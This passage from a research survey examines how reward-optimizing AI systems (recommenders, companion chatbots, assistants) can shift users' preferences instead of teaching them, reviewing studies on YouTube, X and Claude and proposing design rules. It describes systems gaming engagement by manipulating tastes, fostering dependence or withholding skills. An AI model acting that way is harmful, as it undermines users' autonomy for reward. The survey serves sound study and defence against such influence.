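The kitchen model can compare them directly if we add some invented figures. Suppose the partner could teach the player when to fetch a plate. The lesson takes as long as making two soups, and afterwards the team makes 10% more soup. Or the partner could block the plates, which costs one soup, until he turns to the onions. The partner can't usefully do both, because a player who loads onions has no use for what he learned about plates. The table shows the net gain in points over leaving him alone, if both methods are certain to work and there is then time for 30 or 60 soups at the old speed:

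| What the reward counts | Teaching, 30 soups | Blocking, 30 soups | Teaching, 60 soups | Blocking, 60 soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soups only | 25 | −25 | 100 | −25 |
| Soups and his enjoyment | 26 | 32 | 104 | 92 |
| His enjoyment only | 1 | 57 | 4 | 117 |

The person and the two methods are the same in every row. If the reward counts only soups, teaching scores higher and blocking only lowers the reward. If it counts only enjoyment, blocking scores much higher, because the lesson gives him just a few more plates to enjoy. If it counts both, blocking is better over 30 soups and teaching is better over 60, with the switch at 40. A longer horizon favours teaching in this case because the lesson itself lowers the reward more but then adds slightly more per soup.

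A recommender trained on engagement is closest to the last row. Its reward includes people's reactions but nothing they produce, so making people more competent raises the reward only if it changes how they react. A maths tutor rewarded for students' unaided exam results is closer to the first row.

The tradeoff between teaching people and changing their preferences also depends on the person. Someone who already fetches plates at the right moment would gain almost nothing from a lesson, and the lesson would still take time. Kanwal and Tran's review suggests that someone with no settled opinion about onions should be easier to influence than someone who has hated them for years. Teaching therefore compares worst with influence when the person is already skilled and has weak preferences. A system that can detect these differences may teach some people and change the preferences of others.

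To keep Bob converted, the system must also keep choosing what to show him for that purpose, whereas a skill that people practise in their ordinary work needs no such upkeep. This favours teaching when upkeep would take the system a lot of extra effort. But a recommender has to show people something at every step anyway, so maintaining an influence may take it almost no extra effort.

Teaching can be the best policy even when an agent is rewarded for engagement. A chess site might keep players longer if they improve, because better players can enjoy more interesting games. But a language app may lose users once they are fluent. If it is rewarded for days of use, its best policy could be to teach them enough each week to feel they are making progress, but not enough to become fluent.

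## What studies of real users have found

The simulated recommenders changed users' tastes under rules that researchers had written. For real people, the worry rests on three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence:

- **Recommendations change preferences.** Researchers can test this by randomly giving people different recommendations and then measuring what they want. They can build the recommender themselves.
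- **Deployed systems change preferences at scale.** Testing this requires the products people actually use, over realistic periods, and a comparison with similar people who did not use them.
- **Optimization pushes systems toward changing preferences.** Testing this requires comparing systems that differ in their reward or horizon, or one system at different stages of training.

If a researcher reorders a user's feed and the user's opinions change, that supports the claim that recommendations can change people. But because the researcher chose the new order, the result is not evidence of what a company's algorithm would have learned to show that user.

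Studies also differ in what they measure. The simulated recommenders raised engagement by changing preferences for content, meaning what a person wants to watch or read, but most of the experiments with real feeds have measured political attitudes. A viewer can come to want more videos about guns without changing her mind about gun laws. Her political attitudes can change because of new information as well as new wants.

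### Early experiments on ratings and election feeds

Carroll and colleagues cite experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) as evidence that what a recommender displays can affect preferences. The experiments concerned anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to move toward a number they have just seen. For example, a viewer who would have given a programme three stars might give it four after seeing a predicted rating of four.

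Anchoring is relevant to the claim that recommendations change preferences, but a rating is a weak measure of a preference. The viewer may have enjoyed the programme more because of the prediction, or she may have enjoyed it the same amount and used the prediction to decide how many stars to give. A better test would be whether she later chose similar programmes when no predictions were on the screen.

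Experiments during the 2020 US election tested feeds that people were already using on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues published some of the results in 2023. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that the experiments found no evidence that either a simpler feed, with the newest posts first, or exposure to sources on a user's own side affected polarization or political attitudes.

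These results are evidence against the claim that deployed feeds change political attitudes at scale, at least over the length of an election campaign. However, people may keep attitudes that an algorithm has already changed, as the later feed-switching experiment on X suggested. The researchers on the 2020 experiments also worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and could test only interventions the company had approved, according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Neither result shows whether the feeds changed what people wanted to see.

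### Video recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Critics have accused YouTube of two kinds of harmful influence. In a "filter bubble", the service keeps recommending videos that match what a person has already watched. In a "rabbit hole", the recommendations also become more extreme over time. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested both ideas in four experiments with a total of 8,883 people in the United States.

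Researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Three of their experiments tested filter bubbles. Participants gave their opinions, returned about a week later and watched a first video. They then chose the next from four recommendations and continued this way for up to five videos. Some people saw two recommendations supporting each side, while others saw three that matched the side of the video they had just watched and one that opposed it. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

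The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Averaged over the three experiments, liberals who received them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced recommendations, and conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 points less often than conservatives with balanced ones. But even people choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted menus offered more videos from one side. So the change in viewing is not evidence of a change in taste.

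People's choices are better evidence of their preferences when everyone chooses from the same kind of recommendations. Liu and colleagues randomly gave politically moderate participants a liberal or a conservative first video. With balanced recommendations, those who began with a conservative video were no more or less likely to choose liberal videos afterwards than those who began with a liberal one. A single video did not detectably change which side they wanted to hear from, though watching many might.

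Liu and colleagues also found that slanted recommendations barely changed opinions, which they measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They designed the experiments to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, but most comparisons between slanted and balanced recommendations showed no significant difference. The exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, where slanted recommendations made opinions more conservative by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who began with a conservative video.

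Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one, so the measure could detect persuasion. The choice of first video had a clearer effect than the choice of algorithm.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea that increasingly extreme videos change people's opinions. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable effect on opinions compared with the constant ones. Liu and colleagues also analysed transcripts of the videos that YouTube actually recommended, and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones and that recommendations did not become steadily more extreme.

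When Liu and colleagues asked participants in the fourth experiment whether they had learned anything, almost 90% said they had, mentioning topics such as automation and the effects of the minimum wage on businesses and poverty. The kind of sequence made no detectable difference to how much they reported learning. But the pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 misjudged how much they had learned, so these self-reports are weak evidence of teaching. They still suggest that a study recording only opinions could miss a change in what people know.

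These experiments are good evidence against a large, immediate effect on opinions about two familiar issues. They are much weaker evidence about deployed systems, because the recommendations did not adapt to each person's history and no participant watched for months. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, susceptible group. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019, so it may have had effects before then that it no longer has.

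Audits of YouTube have examined what it recommends, often by using automated accounts in place of viewers. Liu and colleagues review several audits with conflicting results. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that the algorithm directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that recommendations quickly stopped reflecting an account's extremist history once the account switched to moderate videos. Automated accounts have no preferences to change, so these audits can establish what YouTube recommends but not how its recommendations affect people.

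### Reordering hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues changed real X feeds without help from the platform. They recruited X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and 1,256 completed the ten-day experiment in the summer of 2024. Each participant installed a browser extension that could reorder posts in their feed as it loaded. The extension left the feeds unchanged for the first three days, which gave the researchers a baseline.

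A language model scored political posts for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. For the remaining seven days, the experiment moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and inserted extra ones into other participants' feeds. Control groups saw their feeds in X's original order.

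The table shows the average effects on 100-point scales, compared with the control groups:

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, in a survey after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth toward the other party, in short surveys within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

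The effects on warmth were still present in the survey after the experiment, while those on emotions were not. *Science* published a later version of the study in 2025, and Northeastern University reports the same effect size for that version, about 2 points in each direction. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with roughly three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The comparison makes a small effect sound large, because nobody checked whether feelings that moved 2 points in one week moved back the next.

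This experiment is strong evidence that the order of a feed can change people's attitudes. Most participants (74%) reported no impact on their experience of X. The experiment doesn't show how much X's own algorithm changes attitudes, because the researchers decided which posts to move. Participants also saw an unusually high share of political posts, about a third of those they viewed. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warns against generalizing from the most heated phase of an election.

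The feed-switching experiment on X is better evidence about scale because it compared the company's own algorithm with the chronological feed. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment also did not check whether people had become better informed, so a warmer feeling toward the other party could have come from correcting an exaggerated picture of it.

### Liking and wanting an AI companion

A chatbot can also change how much people want to talk to chatbots. This effect is closer to the worry about engagement than a change in their politics is. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

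In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for such a gap in a four-week randomized trial of 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions about a month later.

The chatbot was Llama 3.1, an openly available language model from Meta. Kirk and colleagues altered its internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the high settings it joked, expressed simulated emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in getting closer to the user, while at the low settings it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned each person one of five settings and either emotional topics or British policy debates to discuss.

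The table compares people who had the relationship-seeking settings with those who had the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 | The difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.34 | Fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking settings |
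| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 | Rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking settings |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 | Allows for people's answers before the trial |

People grew less fond of a relationship-seeking chatbot but sadder to stop talking to it. A month of talking to it made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. The strongest effects came from a moderately relationship-seeking setting, because people found the highest setting less appealing.

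The answers about future companionship are the best evidence of a preference shift, because they concern what people want to do and random assignment provides the baseline. In the single-session trial, relationship-seeking settings had no significant effect on these answers a month later, so the change seems to require repeated contact.

However, some of these people may have discovered that they enjoy a chatbot's company. The lack of any health benefit and the falling enjoyment count against this explanation. It remains possible, though, because even in the last week people rated the relationship-seeking chatbot as more engaging than others rated the cold one. Some of the new interest could also be instrumental. Relationship-seeking settings made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, and someone who believes this may expect more from an AI's company.

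The evidence that users wanted the chatbot is weaker than the evidence that they liked it. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness with one question a week, and it rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. They also let people choose whether to spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. People whose chatbot was set to seek a relationship were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye than those whose chatbot was set to avoid one.

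Kirk and colleagues found that about 23% of participants grew sadder to stop using the chatbot even as they liked it less. This pattern is a possible sign of dependence, but it isn't enough for a diagnosis. The researchers estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. If the conversations were also about emotional topics rather than politics, it would be one more for every 11 people.

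The trial supports the claim that an AI system's behaviour can change what people want from AI. It doesn't measure how much any commercial product has done so, because participants were paid to use a research system on a schedule.

### Ratings and regret among Claude users

The largest body of evidence on a deployed chatbot comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million of these conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models classify and summarize the conversations. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

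They looked for three ways in which an assistant could leave a person worse off by her own standards:

- **Reality distortion**, in which she comes to believe something false. This would lower her competence.
- **Value judgment distortion**, in which she takes over the assistant's judgments of right and wrong in place of her own. This is the closest of the three to a preference shift, although Sharma and colleagues mean deep guiding values, not everyday wants.
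- **Action distortion**, in which she does something that does not fit her values, such as sending a message the assistant wrote for her. Her preferences may be unchanged.

Transcripts rarely show what users value or what they do afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One example is a user who repeatedly asks whether she is a good person and gets a verdict. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

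The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, they found signs that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs. In 0.018%, or about 270, they found signs that users had taken actions they regretted or disowned. They found no confirmed case of value judgment distortion in this sample, but they could detect one only if the user recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, which someone whose values had changed would have little reason to do.

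Most of the regret was about personal messages. Users sent partners, former partners or relatives texts that Claude had drafted, then came back upset. Some said the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Most users who had adopted false beliefs, such as elaborate theories that someone was watching them, still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or taken on judgments that were not their own. Sharma and colleagues explain that these signs often include expressions of regret.

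A high rating may therefore mean only that the user has not yet noticed a problem. This is an inference from different conversations, since nobody followed the same users from an initial thumbs up to later regret. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the user would have rated a different answer.

These results come from ordinary use of a real product, so they bear on the claim about deployed systems. They show that troubling conversations occur, though only in a small percentage of cases. But there was no comparison group, and users often asked for the verdicts and scripts they received. Someone who already believed her neighbours were spying on her might have found support for that belief elsewhere.

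The counts are also approximate. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so a conversation that a person would call mild could count as moderate.

### Whether optimization is responsible

The studies of real users offer mostly indirect evidence that optimization pushes systems toward changing users' preferences. They can indicate whether a system would earn more reward by influencing people in a certain way, but not whether a company's system learned to do so because of that reward.

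In one of the YouTube experiments, slanted recommendations lengthened the average session by 7.3 minutes among moderates who had started with a liberal video. In another, they shortened it by 4.9 minutes among moderates who had started with a conservative one. Rewarding a recommender for viewing time would therefore favor slanted recommendations for the first group and balanced ones for the second. Opinions barely changed in either group, so the longer sessions are not evidence that changing people's minds raised engagement.

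The evidence on hostile posts is mixed too. In the 2024 version of their study, Piccardi and colleagues found that reordering the feed had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. But according to The Decoder's account of the published study, people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. If so, maximizing engagement could keep hostile posts near the top of the feed, even if changing how people feel about the other party did not itself increase engagement.

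Milli and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between what engagement ranking selects and what users say they want. Such a gap means that engagement is a poor measure of stated preferences, but not that the ranking has changed those preferences. If the ranking had changed users' preferences to match what it selects, the gap would shrink, and the system would appear to serve its users better.

The trial of relationship-seeking AI suggests that developers may have an incentive to build such chatbots. Developers often train models on people's judgments of short interactions, and the relationship-seeking settings had their biggest advantage in the first session. A developer who relied on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy such a chatbot after a month.

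Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model fell between the unaltered Llama and the moderately relationship-seeking setting that had the strongest effects on users. Training on approval could have caused this trend, but developers may also have deliberately made their models friendlier.

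Sharma and colleagues tested a training signal more directly. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores as a reward for the chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to encourage a chatbot to endorse a doubtful belief or take over a decision. For each, they generated 32 answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a preference model to select the highest-scoring one. Selecting from more answers imitates stronger optimization for the preference model's scores.

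The rate of these harmful answers did not change substantially as the preference model had more answers to choose from. If optimization favoured them, the rate should have risen. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, sometimes chose a harmful answer when a better one was available, but had no strong tendency to do so. This is some evidence that this reward does not steadily push towards harmful influence. However, the conversations were artificial, and picking from finished answers is much weaker optimization than training a model to find new ones.

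None of these studies observed a deployed system move from improving users' competence to changing their preferences. The closest evidence comes from the rated Claude conversations, which run from late 2024 to late 2025 and cover several new models. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over that year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

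Sharma and colleagues could not identify what caused the rise. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics cannot fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also have produced part of the rise, because if they made fewer ordinary mistakes, fewer people would leave ratings to complain about those mistakes.

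The rated conversations also don't measure what users could do without help, or what they wanted before and after. To observe the shift, a company would have to keep some randomly chosen users on an older version of its system while giving others each new version, and regularly test both groups' preferences and how well they work without help.

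## Design rules that limit preference change and leave room for teaching

Designers can limit how an AI partner changes what people want without waiting for evidence from deployed systems, and researchers have proposed several rules for doing so. A good rule would stop a partner from blocking the plates but still let it show a player a faster route. Most of the proposed rules are better at preventing the blocking than at allowing the teaching.

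### Keeping the system myopic

A myopic partner has no incentive to block the plates, but it also has no incentive to give a lesson that means fewer soups now. A short horizon still allows clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it can rule out both slow manipulation and teaching someone a complex concept.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic, because a system that makes one choice at a time may still take into account what follows each choice. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the viewer would keep watching in that session. Suppose one video holds a viewer for 10 minutes and leads to 20 more minutes of viewing, while another holds her for 12 minutes and leads to 5 more. A system that counts only the next video picks the second, but one that predicts the whole session picks the first, because it leads to 30 minutes of viewing in total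 rather than 17.

Retraining can strengthen this effect. The company records the sessions that result from the system's choices, trains a new predictor on them and uses it to make the next choices. Each round of predictions therefore reflects better choices later in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle arrives at the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. They caution that real services also filter and reorder recommendations, and that nobody has studied how much this weakens the effect. A designer who wants a myopic system therefore needs to check what period the prediction covers.

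### Scoring by the preferences a person would have had

Another rule keeps the long horizon but scores each moment by what the person would have wanted then if the system had done nothing. If the person's preferences could have developed in several ways, the score is an average weighted by the probability of each. Bob would have kept rejecting conspiracy theories, so showing them to him scores −100 every time. The onion player would have kept enjoying serving, so his partner gets no credit for the player's new enjoyment of onions.

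This rule lets preferences develop, unlike one that uses only a person's initial preferences. If a player would have tired of serving after fifty rounds no matter who their partner was, the scores change after round fifty. The penalized recommenders that served simulated users better, judged by the users' original tastes, used a score of this kind along with two others.

The rule allows teaching that serves goals the person would have had anyway. If a player would still have wanted to deliver soups, teaching her a faster route scores well. However, the designer has to separate the player's beliefs from her preferences. If she would have gone on thinking that fetching plates early wastes time, a system that scores the lesson by that belief will rate it as worthless. The rule also gives no credit for preferences that improve on the baseline, such as a love of classical music that Callard's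 student would never have developed without help.

The rule also fails to block some bad influence. The aspiring poet would have kept his ambition if his assistant had left him alone, so the rule requires the assistant to make him a poet and keep him one, even though he dislikes the life.

A stricter rule closes this gap by forbidding any departure from the baseline. The system may satisfy the person's current preferences only if those preferences still develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy under this rule is to do nothing. Their model treats beliefs as part of a person's cognitive state, so even learning where the plates are would break the rule. A designer could apply the rule to final preferences alone. That would allow most lessons in practical skills, but it would still forbid a music class that succeeded in the way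 Callard's student hoped.

### Removing the reward for changing preferences

An article can get a click today and also make the reader fonder of its subject, which leads to more clicks later. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training a system on only the first effect. They calculate its reward as if the reader's preferences followed an assumed course that the system's actions could not change.

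Invented figures show how this changes the system's choice. Suppose that Article A makes readers keener and Article B doesn't, and that the assumed course gives a 0.52 chance of a click tomorrow whichever article the reader sees today:

| | Chance of a click today | Chance tomorrow, with changed tastes | Ordinary total | Total with assumed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.02 |
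| Article B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.12 |

Ordinary training favours A, while the path-specific objective favours B. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated news service, that objective slowed the drift in readers' preferences. Some drift remained even when the service learned nothing and recommended articles at random.

The method removes the system's incentive to change preferences, but the system may still change them by accident. A partner might stand in front of the plates because that spot suits its own work, and the player could end up loving onions as a result. Carroll and colleagues note that the method assumes these side effects are milder than the effects of a direct incentive. They think Farquhar and colleagues' own simulation shows that this assumption can fail for recommenders.

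This approach could suit teaching well, because the designer chooses which effects earn credit. An engineering tutor could earn reward through improvements in a pupil's physics but not through her growing wish to be an engineer. But the designer would need separate estimates of the pupil's skill and preferences, which her behaviour alone doesn't provide. Removing credit for every change in what people want would also go too far, because a lesson about plates works partly by making the player want to fetch one early.

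### Keeping preferences stationary

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, ask whether a recommender can leave people's tastes roughly as it found them. As in the simulation of penalized recommenders, a person's taste, p, and each item, q, are directions. Her liking for an item is p·q, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two match. After each item, her taste moves to the direction of:

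p + η(p·q)q

Here η (eta) is her sensitivity to recommendations. She moves toward items she likes and away from items she dislikes.

In this model, a service can get near-perfect ratings with almost no skill by picking any item the person likes slightly and showing it repeatedly until her taste matches. High ratings are therefore no evidence that the service found what she originally wanted.

Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose rewarding the service for keeping her current taste close to her initial one. The service can do this by choosing at random among items that pull her taste in different directions. If it always showed the item nearest to her initial taste, her taste would move toward that item unless the two already matched exactly. Suppose 0 degrees is pure comedy, 90 degrees is pure drama, and her taste is at 45. Repeating a film at 30 degrees would draw her taste to 30, but showing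 films at 30 and 60 degrees equally often would keep it near 45. Her liking for each film would then be about 0.97, close to the maximum.

The method works only if the available items surround her taste in the right way. The proof also assumes that her sensitivity falls over time. Otherwise, her taste would keep moving with each new film.

The model contains no skills or beliefs, so it doesn't predict how the rule would affect teaching. A service could presumably teach her facts without changing her tastes. But because the target is her initial taste, the rule also gives the service an incentive to reverse changes she made on her own, such as coming to like jazz through a friend.

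### Capping the size and speed of change

Kanwal and Tran would allow limited influence. At each step, they measure the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and those expected under a baseline. They cap both the distance at each step and the sum of the distances.

For example, suppose a player's liking for onions would stay at 0.2 without the partner, the cap on the gap is 0.1, and the total budget is 1. The partner could raise the player's liking to 0.3 for ten rounds, which would use up the budget, and it would then have to return to 0.2. Even a small change can exceed the budget if it lasts long enough. The caps would also limit a news feed that changed a reader's politics a little each week, because the gap is the distance from the baseline instead of from the previous week.

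Two features of the formula weaken its protection. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap on the gap to limit how fast preferences change, but it would still let the player's liking jump from 0.2 to 0.3 in a single round. To limit speed, a designer would have to cap how much the gap grows between rounds. The formula also compares averages, so a system that is equally likely to make a player love or hate onions might seem to have no effect.

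The proposal handles teaching better than many others because it tracks beliefs separately from preferences. It also requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences not be expected to grow. This would forbid deceiving the player about her partner's speed. It might also forbid a simplification that made a pupil's beliefs less accurate for a week, even if the teacher planned to correct it.

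Correcting a belief can also change preferences, so it can count toward a limit on preference change. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, students' preferences about education rested partly on inaccurate folk theories, and correcting those theories changed the preferences. A limit on changes to all preferences would restrict such lessons, but a limit on changes to final preferences (what someone wants for its own sake) would allow most of them.

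### Influence that every possible self prefers

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, which they call unambiguous desirability, allows a policy only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as inaction. For every cognitive state θ that the system could bring about:

total score of the policy, judged by θ ≥ total score of inaction, judged by θ

Each self scores the whole course of events, including the periods when the person is in a different state.

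The rule permits teaching a skill that all the selves value. Suppose a lesson takes as long as making two soups and afterwards lets a player make 33 soups in the time she would have needed for 30. If she cares only about soups both before and after the lesson, both selves approve, because she gains three soups and loses two. If the time left after the lesson were only enough for ten soups at her old speed, she would gain one soup and lose two, so both selves would reject the lesson.

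In Bob's case, by contrast, the rule allows only inaction. The original Bob gives three steps of inaction a total score of 30. Each time the system influences him, a score of 10 becomes −100, so even one attempt reduces the total to −80, and he blocks every policy that includes one. The converted Bob gives inaction −300, but his objection makes no difference because policies are compared against inaction. The tired Diana blocks her trainer's nudges in the same way, so the rule that protects Bob also prevents whatever good the trainer might do.

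The rule also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose a tutor plans to teach a pupil algebra but could, with different lessons, convince her that all mathematics is worthless. The pupil who came to believe that would rather have had no lessons, so her objection blocks the algebra. The more ways a system could change a person, the more possible selves can object. The rule might therefore forbid a very persuasive system from doing even ordinary teaching.

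The rule always permits inaction, so Carroll and colleagues add a second condition. The system must not choose a permitted policy if another permitted policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the rule now requires the system to persuade Taylor to take up one of the careers. It doesn't determine which one, so whoever controls the system can choose the direction of the preference shift. An assistant that worked for a cookery school, for example, could recommend cooking to everyone in this position.

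Another example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is rather implausible, shows that the rule doesn't require influence to be truthful. A man always drinks one unit of water less per day than he aims to, so he aims for two and drinks one. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. All his possible selves prefer this result to inaction, so the rule allows the assistant to frighten him. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether this is acceptable. Adding Kanwal and Tran's rule on factual errors would at least forbid the assistant from exaggerating the danger.

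Kanwal and Tran object that following unambiguous desirability would often lead a system to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues agree that this is its main weakness. They suggest that if none of a system's possible actions would be acceptable to all of a person's selves, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

### Choosing the baseline

Most of these rules compare the person with a baseline, and the same AI partner can pass or fail depending on which baseline the designer chooses. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics would be 0.2 after a year with a random feed of videos and 0.7 after a year with a human tutor. With a cap of 0.2 on the difference, two AI tutors get opposite verdicts:

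| AI tutor's result | Compared with a random feed | Compared with a human tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her interest to 0.6 | Gap of 0.4, forbidden | Gap of 0.1, allowed |
| Leaves her interest at 0.3 | Gap of 0.1, allowed | Gap of 0.4, forbidden |

Random content also changes people, so a random feed is not a neutral baseline. A human tutor is a more sensible baseline for a school because a tutor has a purpose, but somebody has to choose the tutor. If the tutor's employer wants more engineers, an AI that steers pupils into engineering will appear to have no influence on them.

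A recommender cannot do nothing, because it has to show users something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing real news as inaction because they expect a service that ranks items by users' votes to do this by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, a rule against departing from the baseline would require the service to show clickbait and leave its readers disillusioned.

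A company could exploit this by treating its existing product as the baseline. If Bob's feed already showed him conspiracy theories, the choice would be between continuing to show them and stopping. The converted Bob would lose 200 points at every step if the system stopped, so he would block the change. The rule would then keep conspiracy theories in his feed, although it kept them out under the original baseline.

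Comparing users with randomly chosen people who don't have the system would provide some evidence for the baseline. But those people might spend the time on another company's feed, so the comparison would measure the effect of switching products rather than of having no AI influence. Carroll and colleagues advise more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

### When preventing change is itself a harm

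Ammann argues that people can have good reasons to revise their values, so an AI system that prevents legitimate change harms them even if it never manipulates anyone. A news service could keep a reader's politics fixed for ten years by never showing her a good argument against them. The service would look harmless under most of these rules, especially if the baseline was that her politics would have stayed the same.

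One reply is that a rule based on what would have happened anyway does not prevent change from other sources. Someone whose music service never suggests jazz can still hear it at a friend's house. This reply is reasonable for a single app used occasionally, but weaker for an assistant that chooses a person's news, music and lessons, because few other sources of change remain.

Another reply is that designers should err on the side of restraint, because a missed opportunity may come again, while manipulation can do lasting damage. But Kanwal and Tran point out that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if existing preferences lead to serious harm, as with addiction, discrimination or violence. They argue that preserving a person's agency may require intervention in such cases. This is a good argument for exceptions, but designers then have to decide which preferences are harmful, and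 the baseline was meant to spare them that decision.

Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help one another without a complete theory of whose preferences count, and they think AI assistants might make similarly acceptable compromises. The comparison is more reassuring for a tutor and a single pupil, who can argue about the direction of the lessons, than for a system that makes the same compromise with millions of people, most of whom never learn about it.

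### Rewarding competence and asking about change

A designer could reward teaching directly by paying the system for improvement in what the person can do without it:

reward = unaided score afterwards − unaided score before

The person would choose the goal before working with the system. If the onion player had said that he wanted to serve faster, his partner would earn no reward for blocking the plates or for laying out every plate for him. The partner would earn a reward for showing him when to fetch a plate if he later served faster on his own.

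This rule would allow most teaching of skills, but it isn't enough on its own. People often want a finished task instead of a lesson, so the system would also need a reward for ordinary help. The system might learn to suggest goals that are easy to measure, so someone else should record what the person wants. The tutor who uses physics lessons to produce engineers would still pass, because the pupil's unaided physics would improve whether or not the lessons changed her career preferences. A designer would have to measure those preferences as well.

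The other direct approach is to ask people how they are willing to be changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding these preferences to their model, whose reward functions score events but not the move from one set of preferences to another. Bob could then give a very low score to any conversion by a feed, while Diana could accept nudges she had agreed to on an energetic day. Their scores would no longer be identical, so a single rule could treat them differently. The pupil could ask for all the facts about engineering and medicine and forbid any attempt to favour one.

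The system could also influence these answers, since changing what someone wants may change which influences she accepts. Recording the answers in advance would help, as long as she could revise them later without the system's involvement. They would still be incomplete, because nobody can anticipate every way a partner might affect her.

Researchers have tested very few of these rules on people. Farquhar and colleagues used simulated readers, as did the studies of penalized recommenders. Dean and Morgenstern analysed a mathematical model, Carroll and colleagues worked through small examples of unambiguous desirability, and Kanwal and Tran report no test of their caps. YouTube tested a system with a longer horizon, not a myopic one. Tian and colleagues' robot-arm experiment comes closest to testing a reward for teaching, but its reward was based on an estimate of what people believed, not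 on their unaided performance.
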